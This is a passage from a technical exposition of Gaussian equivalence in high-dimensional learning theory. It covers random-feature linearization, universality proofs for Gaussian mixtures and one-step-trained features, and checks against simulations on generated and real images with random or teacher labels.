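Let the raw input $a$ have $D$ independent standard Gaussian entries, and let feature $i$ be $x_i=\sigma(t_i)$ with $t_i=F_i\cdot a$. The entries of the random vector $F_i$ have variance $1/D$, so $t_i$ is close to standard Gaussian. The correlation between $t_i$ and $t_j$ is $c_{ij}=F_i\cdot F_j$, which is typically about $1/\sqrt D$.

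Now split the activation function into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

$$\sigma(t)=\kappa_0+\kappa_1t+\text{remainder}.$$

With $t$ standard Gaussian, the constants are

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(t)],\qquad\kappa_1=\mathbb E[t\,\sigma(t)],\qquad\kappa_\star^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(t)^2]-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2.$$

This choice makes the remainder uncorrelated with both the constant and $t$, and $\kappa_\star^2$ is its variance. The linear parts of features $i$ and $j$ have covariance $\kappa_1^2c_{ij}$. The remainders contribute only higher powers of $c_{ij}$, which are much smaller. On the diagonal, however, each remainder contributes its full variance. The features therefore have nearly the same means and covariances as

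$$x\approx\kappa_0\mathbf 1+\kappa_1Fa+\kappa_\star z,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $z$ is Gaussian noise independent of $a$.

For the error function, everything has a closed form. Its covariance is $\mathbb E[\operatorname{erf}(t_i)\operatorname{erf}(t_j)]=\tfrac2\pi\arcsin(\tfrac23c_{ij})$, which gives

$$\kappa_0=0,\qquad\kappa_1=\frac{2}{\sqrt{3\pi}}\approx0.651,\qquad\kappa_\star^2=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac23-\frac4{3\pi}\approx0.040.$$

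About 91% of each feature's variance is linear in the input, and the other 9% acts as noise. With $D=784$, as for MNIST, a typical correlation is $1/28$. The exact covariance of two features is then 0.015159, and the linear part alone gives 0.015158.

If the replacement is valid, a classifier trained on random features in the proportional limit behaves like a linear classifier on the raw input with added noise. It can't use the non-linear part of the features, although that changes when $n$ grows like $D^2$.

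### The one-directional central limit condition

Matching means and covariances does not by itself make the errors match. The theorems that close this gap rest on a condition about scores. The central limit theorem makes a score close to Gaussian for many weight vectors, and the condition requires this for all the relevant ones at once. Let $g$ now be a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance as $x$. For every function $\phi$ of bounded slope,

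$$\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal K}\Big|\mathbb E[\phi(\theta\cdot x)]-\mathbb E[\phi(\theta\cdot g)]\Big|\to0,$$

where $\mathcal K$ is a set of allowed weight vectors.

$\mathcal K$ cannot contain every vector. For example, if the features are independent and equal to $\pm1$ with equal probability, and $\phi(s)=|s|$, then a weight vector of length 1 that uses a single feature gives an average $\phi$ of 1, whereas Gaussian features would give 0.798. Spreading the weight equally over 100 features brings the average to 0.796. The condition holds for vectors whose weight is spread over many features, but not for those that concentrate it on a few.

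Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, credit Goldt and colleagues with formally stating the condition and proving it for random features of Gaussian inputs. That proof covered almost any weight vector chosen in advance, but not the weights that training produces. Hu and Lu proved the replacement for trained weights with strongly convex costs, and Montanari and Saeed extended it to a larger class of costs.

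### Swapping the examples one at a time

Hu and Lu's proof uses Lindeberg's method, which replaces the training examples with Gaussian ones one by one. Suppose the first $i-1$ examples are already Gaussian and the rest are still real. Let $\omega$ be the score on example $i$ of a classifier trained without it. By the same argument that gave the training scores, adding the example raises the minimum cost by approximately the Moreau envelope at $\omega$, with parameter $V$. $V$ depends on the example only through its covariance, so it is the same for a real example and its Gaussian replacement. The classifier's weights are independent of the example, so the central limit condition applies to $\omega$, and the average increase in cost is nearly the same for both. Each swap therefore changes the expected cost by an amount that goes to zero as $n$ grows. After all $n$ swaps, the average cost per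 example has changed by no more than the largest of these amounts.

The proof must also show that the trained weights belong to $\mathcal K$. If the labels come from a teacher, the score and the teacher's projection must be jointly Gaussian.

Montanari and Saeed move all the examples at once along a continuous path from the real features to the Gaussian ones, and prove that the free energy hardly changes along it.

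The result so far covers only the minimum of the training cost. To extend it to the test error $h(w)$, Dandi and colleagues add a small multiple, $s\,h(w)$, to the cost. The minimum cost is then a concave function of $s$, and its slope at $s=0$ is the test error of the trained weights. The real and the Gaussian problem have the same limiting minimum for every small $s$. If this limit is differentiable at $s=0$, concavity ensures that the slopes there converge too, so both problems have the same test error. Differentiability is an additional assumption, which would fail if the test error jumped as $s$ passed through zero.

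### Mixtures, class by class

The earlier theorems do not cover ordinary classification, where the label is the class itself, because they apply to labels that depend on linear projections of the input. The central limit condition is also unsuitable for well-separated classes, since the distribution of a good classifier's scores has one peak per class.

Dandi and colleagues impose the condition within each class instead:

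$$\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal K}\Big|\mathbb E[\phi(\theta\cdot x)\mid k]-\mathbb E[\phi(\theta\cdot g)\mid k]\Big|\to0\quad\text{for every class }k.$$

Here $g$ comes from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances as the data. The distribution of scores may have several peaks overall, as long as the scores within each class are Gaussian. Training on the data or on the mixture then gives the same minimum of the training objective and, under the differentiability assumption, the same test error. This is Gaussian equivalence conditional on the class.

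For diagonal class covariances and a smooth convex cost, Dandi and colleagues also prove that the weights have the same distribution in both cases. This proof relies on the mixture theorem, because the replica equations describe the common limit.

They then verify the condition for random features of a Gaussian mixture. The activation function must have three bounded derivatives and average zero on a standard Gaussian input. The error function qualifies, but the rectified linear unit, $\max(0,t)$, does not. Each class mean shifts the input to every neuron, so neuron $i$ in effect applies the function $\sigma(t+F_i\cdot\mu_k)$ to class $k$. They control these shifts in the proof and show that the central limit theorem still holds. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues had used this result without proof when they applied the mixture formulas to random features.

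The proof still requires that the weights lie in a bounded set in which no single weight is too large, and that the loss have bounded slope, so the theorem as stated does not cover the square loss. Dandi and colleagues regard these conditions as technical and suspect that the result holds without them. The raw data must also be a Gaussian mixture. A generative network turns Gaussian noise into images, so its output is a natural next case, but Dandi and colleagues did not prove the condition for networks with trained weights.

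A more basic objection is that the theorem is useful only if the trained weights lie in the set $\mathcal K$. The weights depend on the labels, the loss and the penalty as well as on the features, so the data distribution alone does not determine whether the theorem applies. Yaakoubi and colleagues call this a significant limitation and cite work, including Mai and Liao (2025), in which the trained weights align with a non-Gaussian direction of the data.

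This matters because training favors directions that separate the classes, and those are often the directions with the most structure. If the even digits form several clumps along the line between the even and odd averages, the distribution of their scores will have several peaks, however many pixels the images have. Plotting each class's scores after training shows whether they look Gaussian, but by then one can easily measure the test error directly.

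Yaakoubi and colleagues avoid the condition by extending Gordon's comparison to non-Gaussian data. They predict that a score is the sum of two independent parts. The average weights contribute one part, which may not be Gaussian, and the weights' fluctuations contribute the other, which is Gaussian. The extension to non-Gaussian data is a conjecture, so their formulas are not yet theorems.

### Features after one gradient step

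Unlike random features, which do not depend on the data, the features of a trained network adapt to the task. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, Demir and Doğan (2025) prove an equivalence for the simplest kind of learned features.

The network has $D$ inputs and $d$ hidden neurons, and it maps an input $a$ to features $x=\sigma(Fa)$. Training starts from random weights $F$ and takes one gradient step on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$, which changes the weights to $\hat F=F+\eta G$. Ridge regression then fits the output weights on a new set of examples. The inputs come from a Gaussian mixture in which every class has mean zero and a covariance equal to the identity plus extra variance in a few directions.

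Demir and Doğan show that the gradient is nearly a matrix of rank one:

$$G=uv^\top+\text{a smaller remainder}.$$

The vector $u$ is proportional to the initial output weights, and $v$ is proportional to the average of the input multiplied by its label. The step therefore adds a multiple of $v$ to every neuron's weights, so the network can learn only one direction. If the label is the class, inputs and labels are uncorrelated on average because the means are zero. In that case $v$ is sampling noise, which is strongest in the directions where the data vary most.

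Inputs that vary strongly along $v$ or the high-variance directions can make the features far from Gaussian. But given the class and the input's projections onto these few directions, the rest of the input acts on the neurons like random noise, so the random-feature argument applies again. Demir and Doğan prove conditional Gaussian equivalence in this setting, meaning that Gaussian features with the same means and covariances, conditional on the class and these projections, give the same training error. Under one further assumption, the test error is also the same.

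A second theorem replaces the activation function with a polynomial plus noise. The polynomial's degree depends on the learning rate multiplied by the largest variance of the data in any direction. The table gives the degree for each range of $\gamma$, where this product grows like $D^\gamma$. It also gives the variance that remains as noise when the activation is the error function and its inputs have variance 1.

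| $\gamma$ | Degree | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 2 | 0.040 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | 4 | 0.009 |
| 4/5 to 5/6 | 5 | 0.002 |

The first row is the random-feature formula with $\kappa_0$, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_\star$, so a small step leaves the features effectively linear. A larger step or more widely spread data makes more of the activation function usable. The error function is odd, so it has no quadratic or quartic part and the noise falls only at odd degrees. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the required degree goes to infinity, and the polynomial theorem does not cover $\gamma=1$.

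In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the test errors of the network and the polynomial model closely matched for three activation functions. A polynomial model also came close to the network on images of clothing from a generative network, but only after Demir and Doğan subtracted each class's mean, rescaled the images and added noise to make the data satisfy their assumptions. Subtracting the means removes the difference between the class averages, which is the main information a linear classifier on raw pixels would use.

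Fully trained features are much further from random ones. The networks in Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues' experiments had several layers and trained for up to 200 full passes through the data. Their first-layer weights can learn many directions, and later layers build on the earlier ones. Demir and Doğan's proof also needs the output weights to be fitted to new examples, so that the features do not depend on those examples. In Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues' clothing experiment, the network had trained on the full data set, including the images later used to fit the classifier. The proof covers only ridge regression on the features, not logistic regression. Gaussian equivalence for fully trained features remains a conjecture, which Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues state for "a wide class" of data distributions and feature maps without defining that class.

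## Simulations on synthetic data and on generated images

The equations can mispredict a real learning curve mainly because real data sets are finite and real features are not Gaussian. Simulations separate these two causes. Synthetic mixtures are exactly Gaussian, so any error in the prediction comes from finite size. Images from a generative network are not Gaussian, but the network can produce millions of them, so their means and covariances are known almost exactly.

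### The size of finite-size effects

The coin-flip example that illustrated Gordon's comparison has an exact answer at any size. There the equations predict a score variance of $Q=1/(\alpha-1)$. For finite $n$ and $d$, standard facts about Gaussian matrices give

$$Q=\frac{n\,B}{C},$$

where $B$ is the fraction of the labels' squared length that the fit reproduces, and $C$ is an independent chi-squared variable with $n-d+1$ degrees of freedom. The average of $Q$ is $d/(n-d-1)$.

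| $d$ | $\alpha$ | Predicted $Q$ | Exact average | Standard deviation between training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1.010 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 100 | 111 | 59 |

With 1,000 features and $\alpha=2$, the prediction is off by 0.1% on average, although results from individual training sets vary around it by about 5%. Averaging over 100 training sets reduces this variation to about 0.5%. Near the double descent peak, the prediction's accuracy depends on $n-d$, the number of examples minus the number of features. At $\alpha=1.01$ this difference is only 10, and the limiting formula predicts any single fit poorly.

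### Separability with several clusters

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues ran a harder test with the cross-entropy loss, which has no such exact solution. They simulated mixtures of two to five equally common round clusters with $d=1000$ features and variance $\Delta=\tfrac12$. The centres were random, each about 1 unit from the origin, so any two were about $\sqrt2$ apart. They used a ridge penalty of $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and averaged over 100 data sets. The measured training and test errors agreed with the predictions for every number of clusters.

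In each case the training error was zero up to the separability threshold and positive above it, and the test error had its cusp at the threshold. The threshold fell as the variance grew, and it rose with the number of clusters $K$.

For two clusters, Gordon's comparison gives the threshold explicitly. Let $s$ be half the distance between the centres divided by $\sqrt\Delta$, and let $\xi$ be a standard Gaussian variable. Then

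$$\alpha^*=\max_{0\le r\le1}\frac{1-r^2}{\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,\xi-rs)^2\big]},$$

where $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the line joining the centres. For the simulated clusters $s=1$, which gives $\alpha^*\approx3.70$. Doubling the variance lowers the threshold to about 2.73. As the variance goes to infinity the features lose all relation to the labels, and the threshold falls to Cover's value of 2.

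Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues attribute the rise with $K$ to the smaller clusters, which contain only $n/K$ points each at fixed $\alpha$. A larger $K$ also means more inequalities, since each example has to satisfy $K-1$ of them, one for every wrong class. But the number of inequalities per weight is still $\alpha$, because the classifier has $K-1$ independent weight vectors.

### When a strong ridge penalty is best

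For three balanced clusters with equal variance, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues found that the test error approaches the best possible value as the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows. As with two clouds, a strong penalty keeps the weights small. The cross-entropy loss is then nearly linear in the scores, and each class's weight vector becomes a multiple of that class's average, minus a part that all classes share. The classifier therefore picks the class whose average has the largest inner product with the input.

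For an input from class 1, these inner products are, up to a common factor,

$$1+\eta\,\xi_1,\quad \eta\,\xi_2,\;\dots,\;\eta\,\xi_K,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\Delta\Big(1+\frac{K\Delta}{\alpha}\Big)},$$

with independent standard Gaussian $\xi_k$. The optimal rule for unknown random centres compares the same quantities. With $K=3$, $\Delta=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=2$, it makes mistakes on about 34.7% of inputs. If the centres were known, the error would be 25.5%.

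A very strong penalty is no longer best when the clusters have different variances. For the two clouds with variances $\tfrac1{10}$ and $\tfrac1{100}$, the best $\lambda$ was finite. Examples from the tighter cloud locate the centres more precisely, so they should count for more. In the equations for the square loss, the pull of an example is $(y-\omega)/(1+V_k)$, and $V_k$ is larger for the wider cloud, so a moderate penalty gives its examples less weight. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, both $V_k$ go to zero, so all examples count equally.

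Without an offset, the accuracy of the learned direction depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. Lowering $\lambda$ from infinity raises this ratio by a fraction of about $2\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)/(\lambda\bar\Delta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ and $\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)$ are the mean and variance of the two cloud variances. The gain is zero only when both clouds have the same variance.

### Ridge and lasso on sparse means

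The $\ell_1$ penalty should help when only a few features carry information. Combined with the square loss, it gives the lasso. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues compared the lasso with ridge regression on two clusters with opposite means, in which only a tenth of the features had a non-zero mean. These informative features had variance $\Delta_1=0.1$, and the others had variance $\Delta_2$. For each method, the researchers used the penalty strength with the lowest test error. Simulations with 1,000 features followed the predicted curves.

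Given enough examples, the lasso did considerably better when the uninformative features varied at least as much as the informative ones. When the uninformative features varied less, the two methods performed similarly.

The ridge equations explain the difference. Writing $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ for sums over the two classes, the uninformative features add

$$0.9\,\frac{\hat Q\,\Delta_2^2}{(\lambda+\hat V\Delta_2)^2}$$

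to the variance of the scores. If $\Delta_2$ is small this is negligible, so there is little for the lasso to remove. If $\Delta_2$ is large it approaches $0.9\,\hat Q/\hat V^2$, which does not contain $\lambda$ explicitly. A stronger ridge penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the weights on low-variance features most, and here those are the informative ones. The lasso can set the weights on noisy features to exactly zero.

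Where the lasso had the lower test error, it had the higher training loss, so choosing between the methods by training loss would have been misleading. Unexpectedly, the best $\ell_1$ penalty was vanishingly small when $\Delta_2$ was at least ten times $\Delta_1$ and examples were scarce. With such a penalty, the lasso solution is the exact fit to the labels with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

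### Generated CIFAR10 images

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues tested the single-Gaussian formulas on much more realistic data, using three neural networks.

The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. This generator was trained on CIFAR10 and turned 100 independent Gaussian numbers into a colour image of $32\times32$ pixels.

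The labels came from a network trained to separate the odd-numbered from the even-numbered classes of real CIFAR10 images, an arbitrary grouping. The network classified 75 to 78% of these images correctly. Its last layer served as the teacher vector $\theta$ and its earlier layers as the teacher's feature map.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues trained a separate feature network on 30,000 generated images with these labels. They saved its weights before training and after 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data. At each stage they froze the network, removed its last layer and fitted an almost unpenalized logistic regression to the remaining features. They used new images for this fit, so the features did not depend on the images being fitted.

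The inputs to the formulas are the feature spectrum $\sigma_i$, the teacher's projection $c_i$ on it and the variance $\tau$, all estimated by sampling. Each sample is an image generated from 100 new Gaussian numbers and passed through both the labelling network and the feature network. Averaging products of the resulting activations gives the covariances. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues used a million images and reported a precision of about $10^{-5}$.

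The large sample matters because the formulas depend on the whole spectrum. Suppose there are 2,304 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. The estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.91 to 1.10 with a million images, but from about 0.65 to 1.43 with 60,000, the size of the full CIFAR10 data set.

The predicted test errors and training losses closely matched averages over ten runs at all four stages of training. This is evidence that Gaussian equivalence holds well beyond the cases where it has been proved, since the features came from several trained layers and the loss was logistic.

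Surprisingly, the untrained network, whose features are random, gave a lower test error than the same network early in training. The theory reproduces this result when given the covariances, but it does not explain why early training changes them in a way that raises the error.

The separability threshold, the sample ratio at which the training loss rises above zero, was also lower for the features from pass 50 than for those from pass 200. The later features had better training and test performance. Training can raise the threshold by making the features better predictors of the labels, and therefore easier to separate. It can also lower the threshold by concentrating the features in fewer directions. For example, if the features vary in only a tenth of the directions, random labels stop being separable at $\alpha=0.2$ instead of 2.

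In a simpler experiment, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues fitted a logistic regression directly to the pixels of generated greyscale images. The learning curves again matched the theory, and a histogram of the scores at $n=2048$ and $d=1024$ had the predicted Gaussian shape. The theory did not match the results on real CIFAR10 images with their own labels.

### Deep features and the Gram matrix

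Earlier theory had already given a reason to expect such agreement. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) concerns the Gram matrix $G=XX^\top/d$, which holds the inner products between all pairs of feature vectors. It proves that, for a broad class of data that includes GAN images and their deep features, the large-scale behaviour of $G$ depends only on the mean and covariance of each class. The eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of $G$ are therefore the same as for a Gaussian mixture.

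This bears directly on ridge regression. Without an offset, the differences between the labels and the training scores are

$$\lambda\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

so $G$ and the labels determine the training loss. The theorem gives a limiting formula for exactly this kind of inverse. Logistic regression has no such closed form, and the test error also involves new examples, so the theorem doesn't settle either.

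Seddik and colleagues checked the result on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. They computed features with three standard image networks and compared each Gram matrix with that of a matching Gaussian mixture. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors agreed, both for the generated images and for real ImageNet photographs of the same three classes. They did not measure learning curves, and two data sets with similar Gram matrices can still give different classification errors.

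### Generated images with class labels

In the CIFAR10 experiment, a teacher labelled the images, but testing the mixture model requires images that already belong to classes. A conditional GAN provides these because its generator takes a class label as input along with the noise.

Dandi and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. They computed 1,176 random features of each generated image and estimated the mean and covariance of every class from a million samples. They then trained classifiers to separate even-numbered from odd-numbered classes, using either the features of the generated images or draws from the matching mixture of ten Gaussians. The two kinds of data gave nearly identical training and test errors, for both logistic and ridge regression. Because the mixture had a separate Gaussian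 for each type of clothing, it preserved the differences between types that share a label.

A larger test used diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, generated 10,240 colour images of $64\times64$ pixels for each of 20 ImageNet classes. They trained linear classifiers directly on the 12,288 pixel values, with 128 to 4,096 training images per class. For several choices of classes, the test accuracies matched those of classifiers trained on a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances.

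The match is notable because the covariances violate the assumptions of most proofs. Their eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, from $i^{-1}$ to $i^{-1.4}$, so a few directions held much of the variance. Proofs often require all eigenvalues to be of similar size, which makes the length of a feature vector almost constant. But for a Gaussian vector with variances $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\dots$, the squared length has a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 1.47, however many features there are.

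Ghane and colleagues, however, estimated each class covariance from fewer images than there were pixels, so the fitted Gaussian has no variance in at least 2,049 directions. The images probably vary little in those directions, because the eigenvalues fall quickly, but they came from the same pool as the training sets, and the comparison is weaker than one based on a million images. The main runs also applied the squared error to class probabilities, which is not a convex loss, so they test the Gaussian replacement but not the replica formulas.

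### Why smooth generators favour the theory

These generators all apply a Lipschitz function to Gaussian noise, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Ordinary network layers are Lipschitz, and the constant $L$ for a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Seddik and colleagues note that GAN training often limits these constants to keep training stable.

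A classifier's score on a generated image is then also a Lipschitz function $f$ of the noise $z$. For any such function,

$$P\big(|f(z)-\mathbb E f(z)|>t\big)\le 2\,e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of noise inputs or pixels. Large deviations are about as rare as they are for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $L$.

A score can have light tails without being Gaussian. For example, if $z$ is a single standard Gaussian variable, $\tanh(5z)$ is a Lipschitz function of $z$ with $L=5$, but about 77% of its values lie within 0.1 of $+1$ or $-1$. A Gaussian shape also requires averaging over many sources of randomness. For this step, Dandi and colleagues cite a theorem of Sergey Bobkov, by which features with identity covariance and nearly constant length have projections close to Gaussian in almost all directions. The theorem does not identify the exceptional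 directions, and training may favour one of them.

For a single-layer generator, *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020), by Goldt and colleagues, gives checkable conditions on the network weights. When these conditions hold, the few projections that matter are jointly close to Gaussian even though the images are not. No comparable result covers the trained deep generators in these experiments. The experiments could have failed, since the CIFAR10 generator had only 100 independent inputs to average over.

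### What generated images can leave out

A generator may produce convincing individual images and still misrepresent the data distribution. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) raises this concern about GANs and other networks that turn noise into data in a single pass.

Generated data are likely to omit rare, extreme examples. In *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, Tam and Dunson (2025) proved that standard networks fed Gaussian noise always produce light-tailed outputs, and that neither more training data nor a larger network changes this. They extended the result to diffusion models. When they trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the generated points matched the centre of the data but had no outliers. A GAN trained on daily stock market returns also missed the extremes.

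The theorem matters less for photographs than for stock returns. Pixel values are bounded, so the scores of real photographs can't have heavy tails in the strict sense either. And if $L$ is very large, the bound permits distributions that look heavy-tailed over any observable range. But a generator can still produce too few unusual images, which are the ones that would appear in the tails of the scores.

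Gaps between groups are another problem. A continuous function of Gaussian noise cannot jump from one group of images to another, so some of its outputs must lie in between. Suppose a gap of width $D$ separates two equally large groups. Gaussian geometry then forces at least a fraction

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right)-1$$

of the images into the gap, which is 4% when $D/L=0.1$. A conditional GAN avoids this between classes, because the class label can switch the function. Within a class the restriction remains. If real photographs of one class form several distinct clumps, the generator tends to blur them together, and this brings the scores closer to the single Gaussian peak that the theory assumes.

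The labels can make the problem easier too. In the CIFAR10 experiment, a network with a smooth score labelled the generated images, whereas people labelled the real ones. The two datasets therefore differ in both images and labels, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes the theory to fail.

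## Real images with random or artificial labels

To separate the effects of images and labels on the theory, these tests keep the real images and replace only their labels. The new labels are either coin flips or the output of a teacher drawn at random. In most tests the Gaussian formulas fit real images well, but part of the agreement follows from linear algebra and would appear with any data.

### Coin-flip labels

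In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022, published in *Physical Review E* in 2024), Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues gave every input a label of $+1$ or $-1$ at random. No classifier can predict random labels on new inputs, so the test error is 50% whatever the features are. The theory instead predicts the training loss, which measures how well the classifier can memorise the labels.

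Their theorem concerns a mixture of Gaussian clouds with different means but the same covariance $\Sigma$. In the proportional limit, the minimum training loss is the same as for a single Gaussian cloud with covariance $\Sigma$. As the penalty goes to zero, the loss also becomes independent of $\Sigma$.

The means drop out because using them cannot lower the loss. Suppose the weights give cloud $k$ an average score $m_k$. Since each label is a coin flip, this shifts the product $ys$ of label and score by $+m_k$ or $-m_k$ with equal probability. For a convex loss that depends only on $ys$, the average loss over the two shifts is never lower than the loss with no shift. The best weights therefore have $m_k=0$, and clouds with the same covariance act as one cloud because their average scores are all zero.

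The covariance $\Sigma$ drops out for a simpler reason. Replacing the features $x$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$ and the weights $w$ by $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ leaves every score, and therefore the minimum loss, unchanged. This is exact for any data set with an invertible $\Sigma$. The argument fails with a ridge penalty, because the new weights have a different length.

Above the separability threshold, the equations for a vanishing penalty reduce to two:

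$$\alpha\,\big(1-\mathbb E[h']\big)=1,\qquad \alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(h-\omega)^2\big]=Q,\qquad \omega=\sqrt Q\,\xi,$$

where $h=\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)$ for the label $+1$. At four examples per feature, they give a training loss of 0.375 for the square loss and about 0.61 for the hinge loss. Weights of zero would give 0.5 and 1.

In experiments, Gerace and colleagues found the same agreement with Gaussian data on a broad range of real data sets. A Gaussian mixture can approximate any distribution, but this may not explain the fit, because the theorem requires the clouds to share a covariance and their number to stay fixed as the number of features grows. Approximating the distribution of real images closely could require an enormous number of clouds.

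### Agreement that any data would give

For the square loss without a penalty, a match says nothing about the images. The textbook rule for fitting $d$ weights to $n$ pure-noise labels makes the average training loss exactly

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)$$

for any linearly independent features, Gaussian or not.

The separability threshold at $\alpha=2$ is just as general. Cover counted the labellings that a linear classifier without an offset can fit. The count is

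$$2\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{j},$$

as long as every set of $d$ examples is linearly independent. At $n=2d$ this is exactly half of all $2^n$ labellings, wherever the points lie.

A match between theory and experiment is informative only if the two could have differed. They could have differed for the hinge and logistic losses above the threshold, because the values of these losses depend on the spread of the scores, and for any loss with a finite penalty.

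### Labels from a random teacher

A teacher makes the test error meaningful again, because the labels now follow a rule that the classifier can learn. Pesce and colleagues discarded the labels of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR10 and computed 2,000 random features of each image. The activation was the error function, the hyperbolic tangent or the sign, with a different one for each data set. They then drew a teacher vector $\theta$ with independent standard Gaussian entries and set

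$$y=\frac{\theta\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt\delta\,\xi$$

for ridge regression, or the sign of this number for logistic regression. The noise variance $\delta$ was 0.3 or 3.

Their theory starts from a Gaussian mixture with such a teacher and simplifies it step by step. Each later row of the table keeps the first row's conditions and adds the ones shown.

| What stops mattering | Condition | Errors covered |
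|---|---|---|
| The cluster means | Teacher uncorrelated with the means, symmetric loss and teacher, ridge penalty | Training and test |
| The division into clusters | All clusters share one covariance | Training and test |
| The shared covariance | One shared covariance, vanishing penalty and a unique best weight vector | Training and test |
| Differences between the cluster covariances | Square loss, noisy linear teacher, vanishing penalty, $\alpha>1$ | Training only |

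The results depend on the replica equations for this model. Pesce and colleagues argue that the message-passing proof for ordinary mixtures carries over, but they do not write out a proof for this model.

In the first row, "uncorrelated" means two things. For all clusters $k$ and $k'$, both

$$\frac{\theta\cdot\mu_k}{\sqrt d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma_{k'}S\,\mu_k}{\sqrt d}$$

must go to zero, where $S$ is the inverse matrix from the ridge equations. The second condition is needed because the classifier does not learn $\theta$ itself. It learns a version that favours high-variance directions, and this version can line up with a mean even when $\theta$ does not. The symmetry condition says that reversing a teacher's projection reverses its label, and that reversing both label and score leaves the loss unchanged.

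Under these conditions, the equations have a solution in which every cluster has an average score of zero. Positive and negative pulls then balance by symmetry, so nothing draws the weights towards the means and the average scores stay at zero. Clusters that also share a covariance are indistinguishable to the classifier, so a single Gaussian cloud can replace them. The last step simplifies the covariance with the change of variables used for coin-flip labels, except that here it also changes the teacher. The variance of the teacher's projection still matters.

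A random teacher meets the conditions if the means keep a fixed length as $d$ grows. With 2,000 features and a mean of length 1, the typical overlap $\theta\cdot\mu/\sqrt d$ is only 0.022. Real images may not satisfy this assumption. If differences between class means account for a fifth of the variance of every feature, they account, on average, for a fifth of the variance of a random teacher's projection, regardless of the number of features.

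The fit was nevertheless very good. With a vanishing penalty, the training and test errors on all three data sets followed the formulas for a Gaussian cloud with identity covariance, at both noise levels. The formulas also captured the double descent peak of ridge regression at $\alpha=1$. For penalty strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10, Pesce and colleagues instead used the covariance measured on the features, and the predictions again matched the errors for ridge regression on CIFAR10 and logistic regression on MNIST. The error bars came from 30 runs.

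The means theorem alone does not explain this, because the classes of real images can have different covariances. Pesce and colleagues infer that random features make the clusters similar enough.

### A common separability threshold

When a teacher generates the labels, the separability threshold follows from the theorem on shared covariances, which implies that a mixture becomes inseparable at the same sample ratio as a single Gaussian cloud with the same noise level. Cover's count does not give this threshold because the label patterns are no longer equally likely.

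For Gaussian features, Gordon's comparison gives this ratio. If the teacher's projection has variance 1 and the label is the sign of the projection plus noise of variance $\delta$, then

$$\frac1{\alpha^*}=\min_\phi\;\frac{\phi-\sin\phi\cos\phi}{\pi\,\big(1-(1+\delta)\cos^2\phi\big)},$$

where $\phi$ ranges over angles up to $\pi/2$ for which the denominator is positive. The threshold is about 3.86 for $\delta=0.3$ and 2.25 for $\delta=3$. It falls to 2 as the noise overwhelms the teacher, and grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

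In Pesce and colleagues' logistic regressions on real images, the training loss rose from zero at the threshold predicted for Gaussian data. This agreement is better evidence for the Gaussian theory than the agreement for coin-flip labels, because no counting argument guarantees it. A different joint distribution of features and labels could have moved the threshold.

### Clusters with different covariances

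The last row of the table covers only the training error. For the square loss with a vanishing penalty and $\alpha>1$, the equations give

$$\text{training error}=\delta\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{1+V_k},\qquad\text{test error}=\delta\sum_k\rho_k(1+V_k),$$

where the error is the mean squared difference between label and score, without the factor of $\tfrac12$. The first sum always equals $1-1/\alpha$, but the second depends on how unequal the $V_k$ are.

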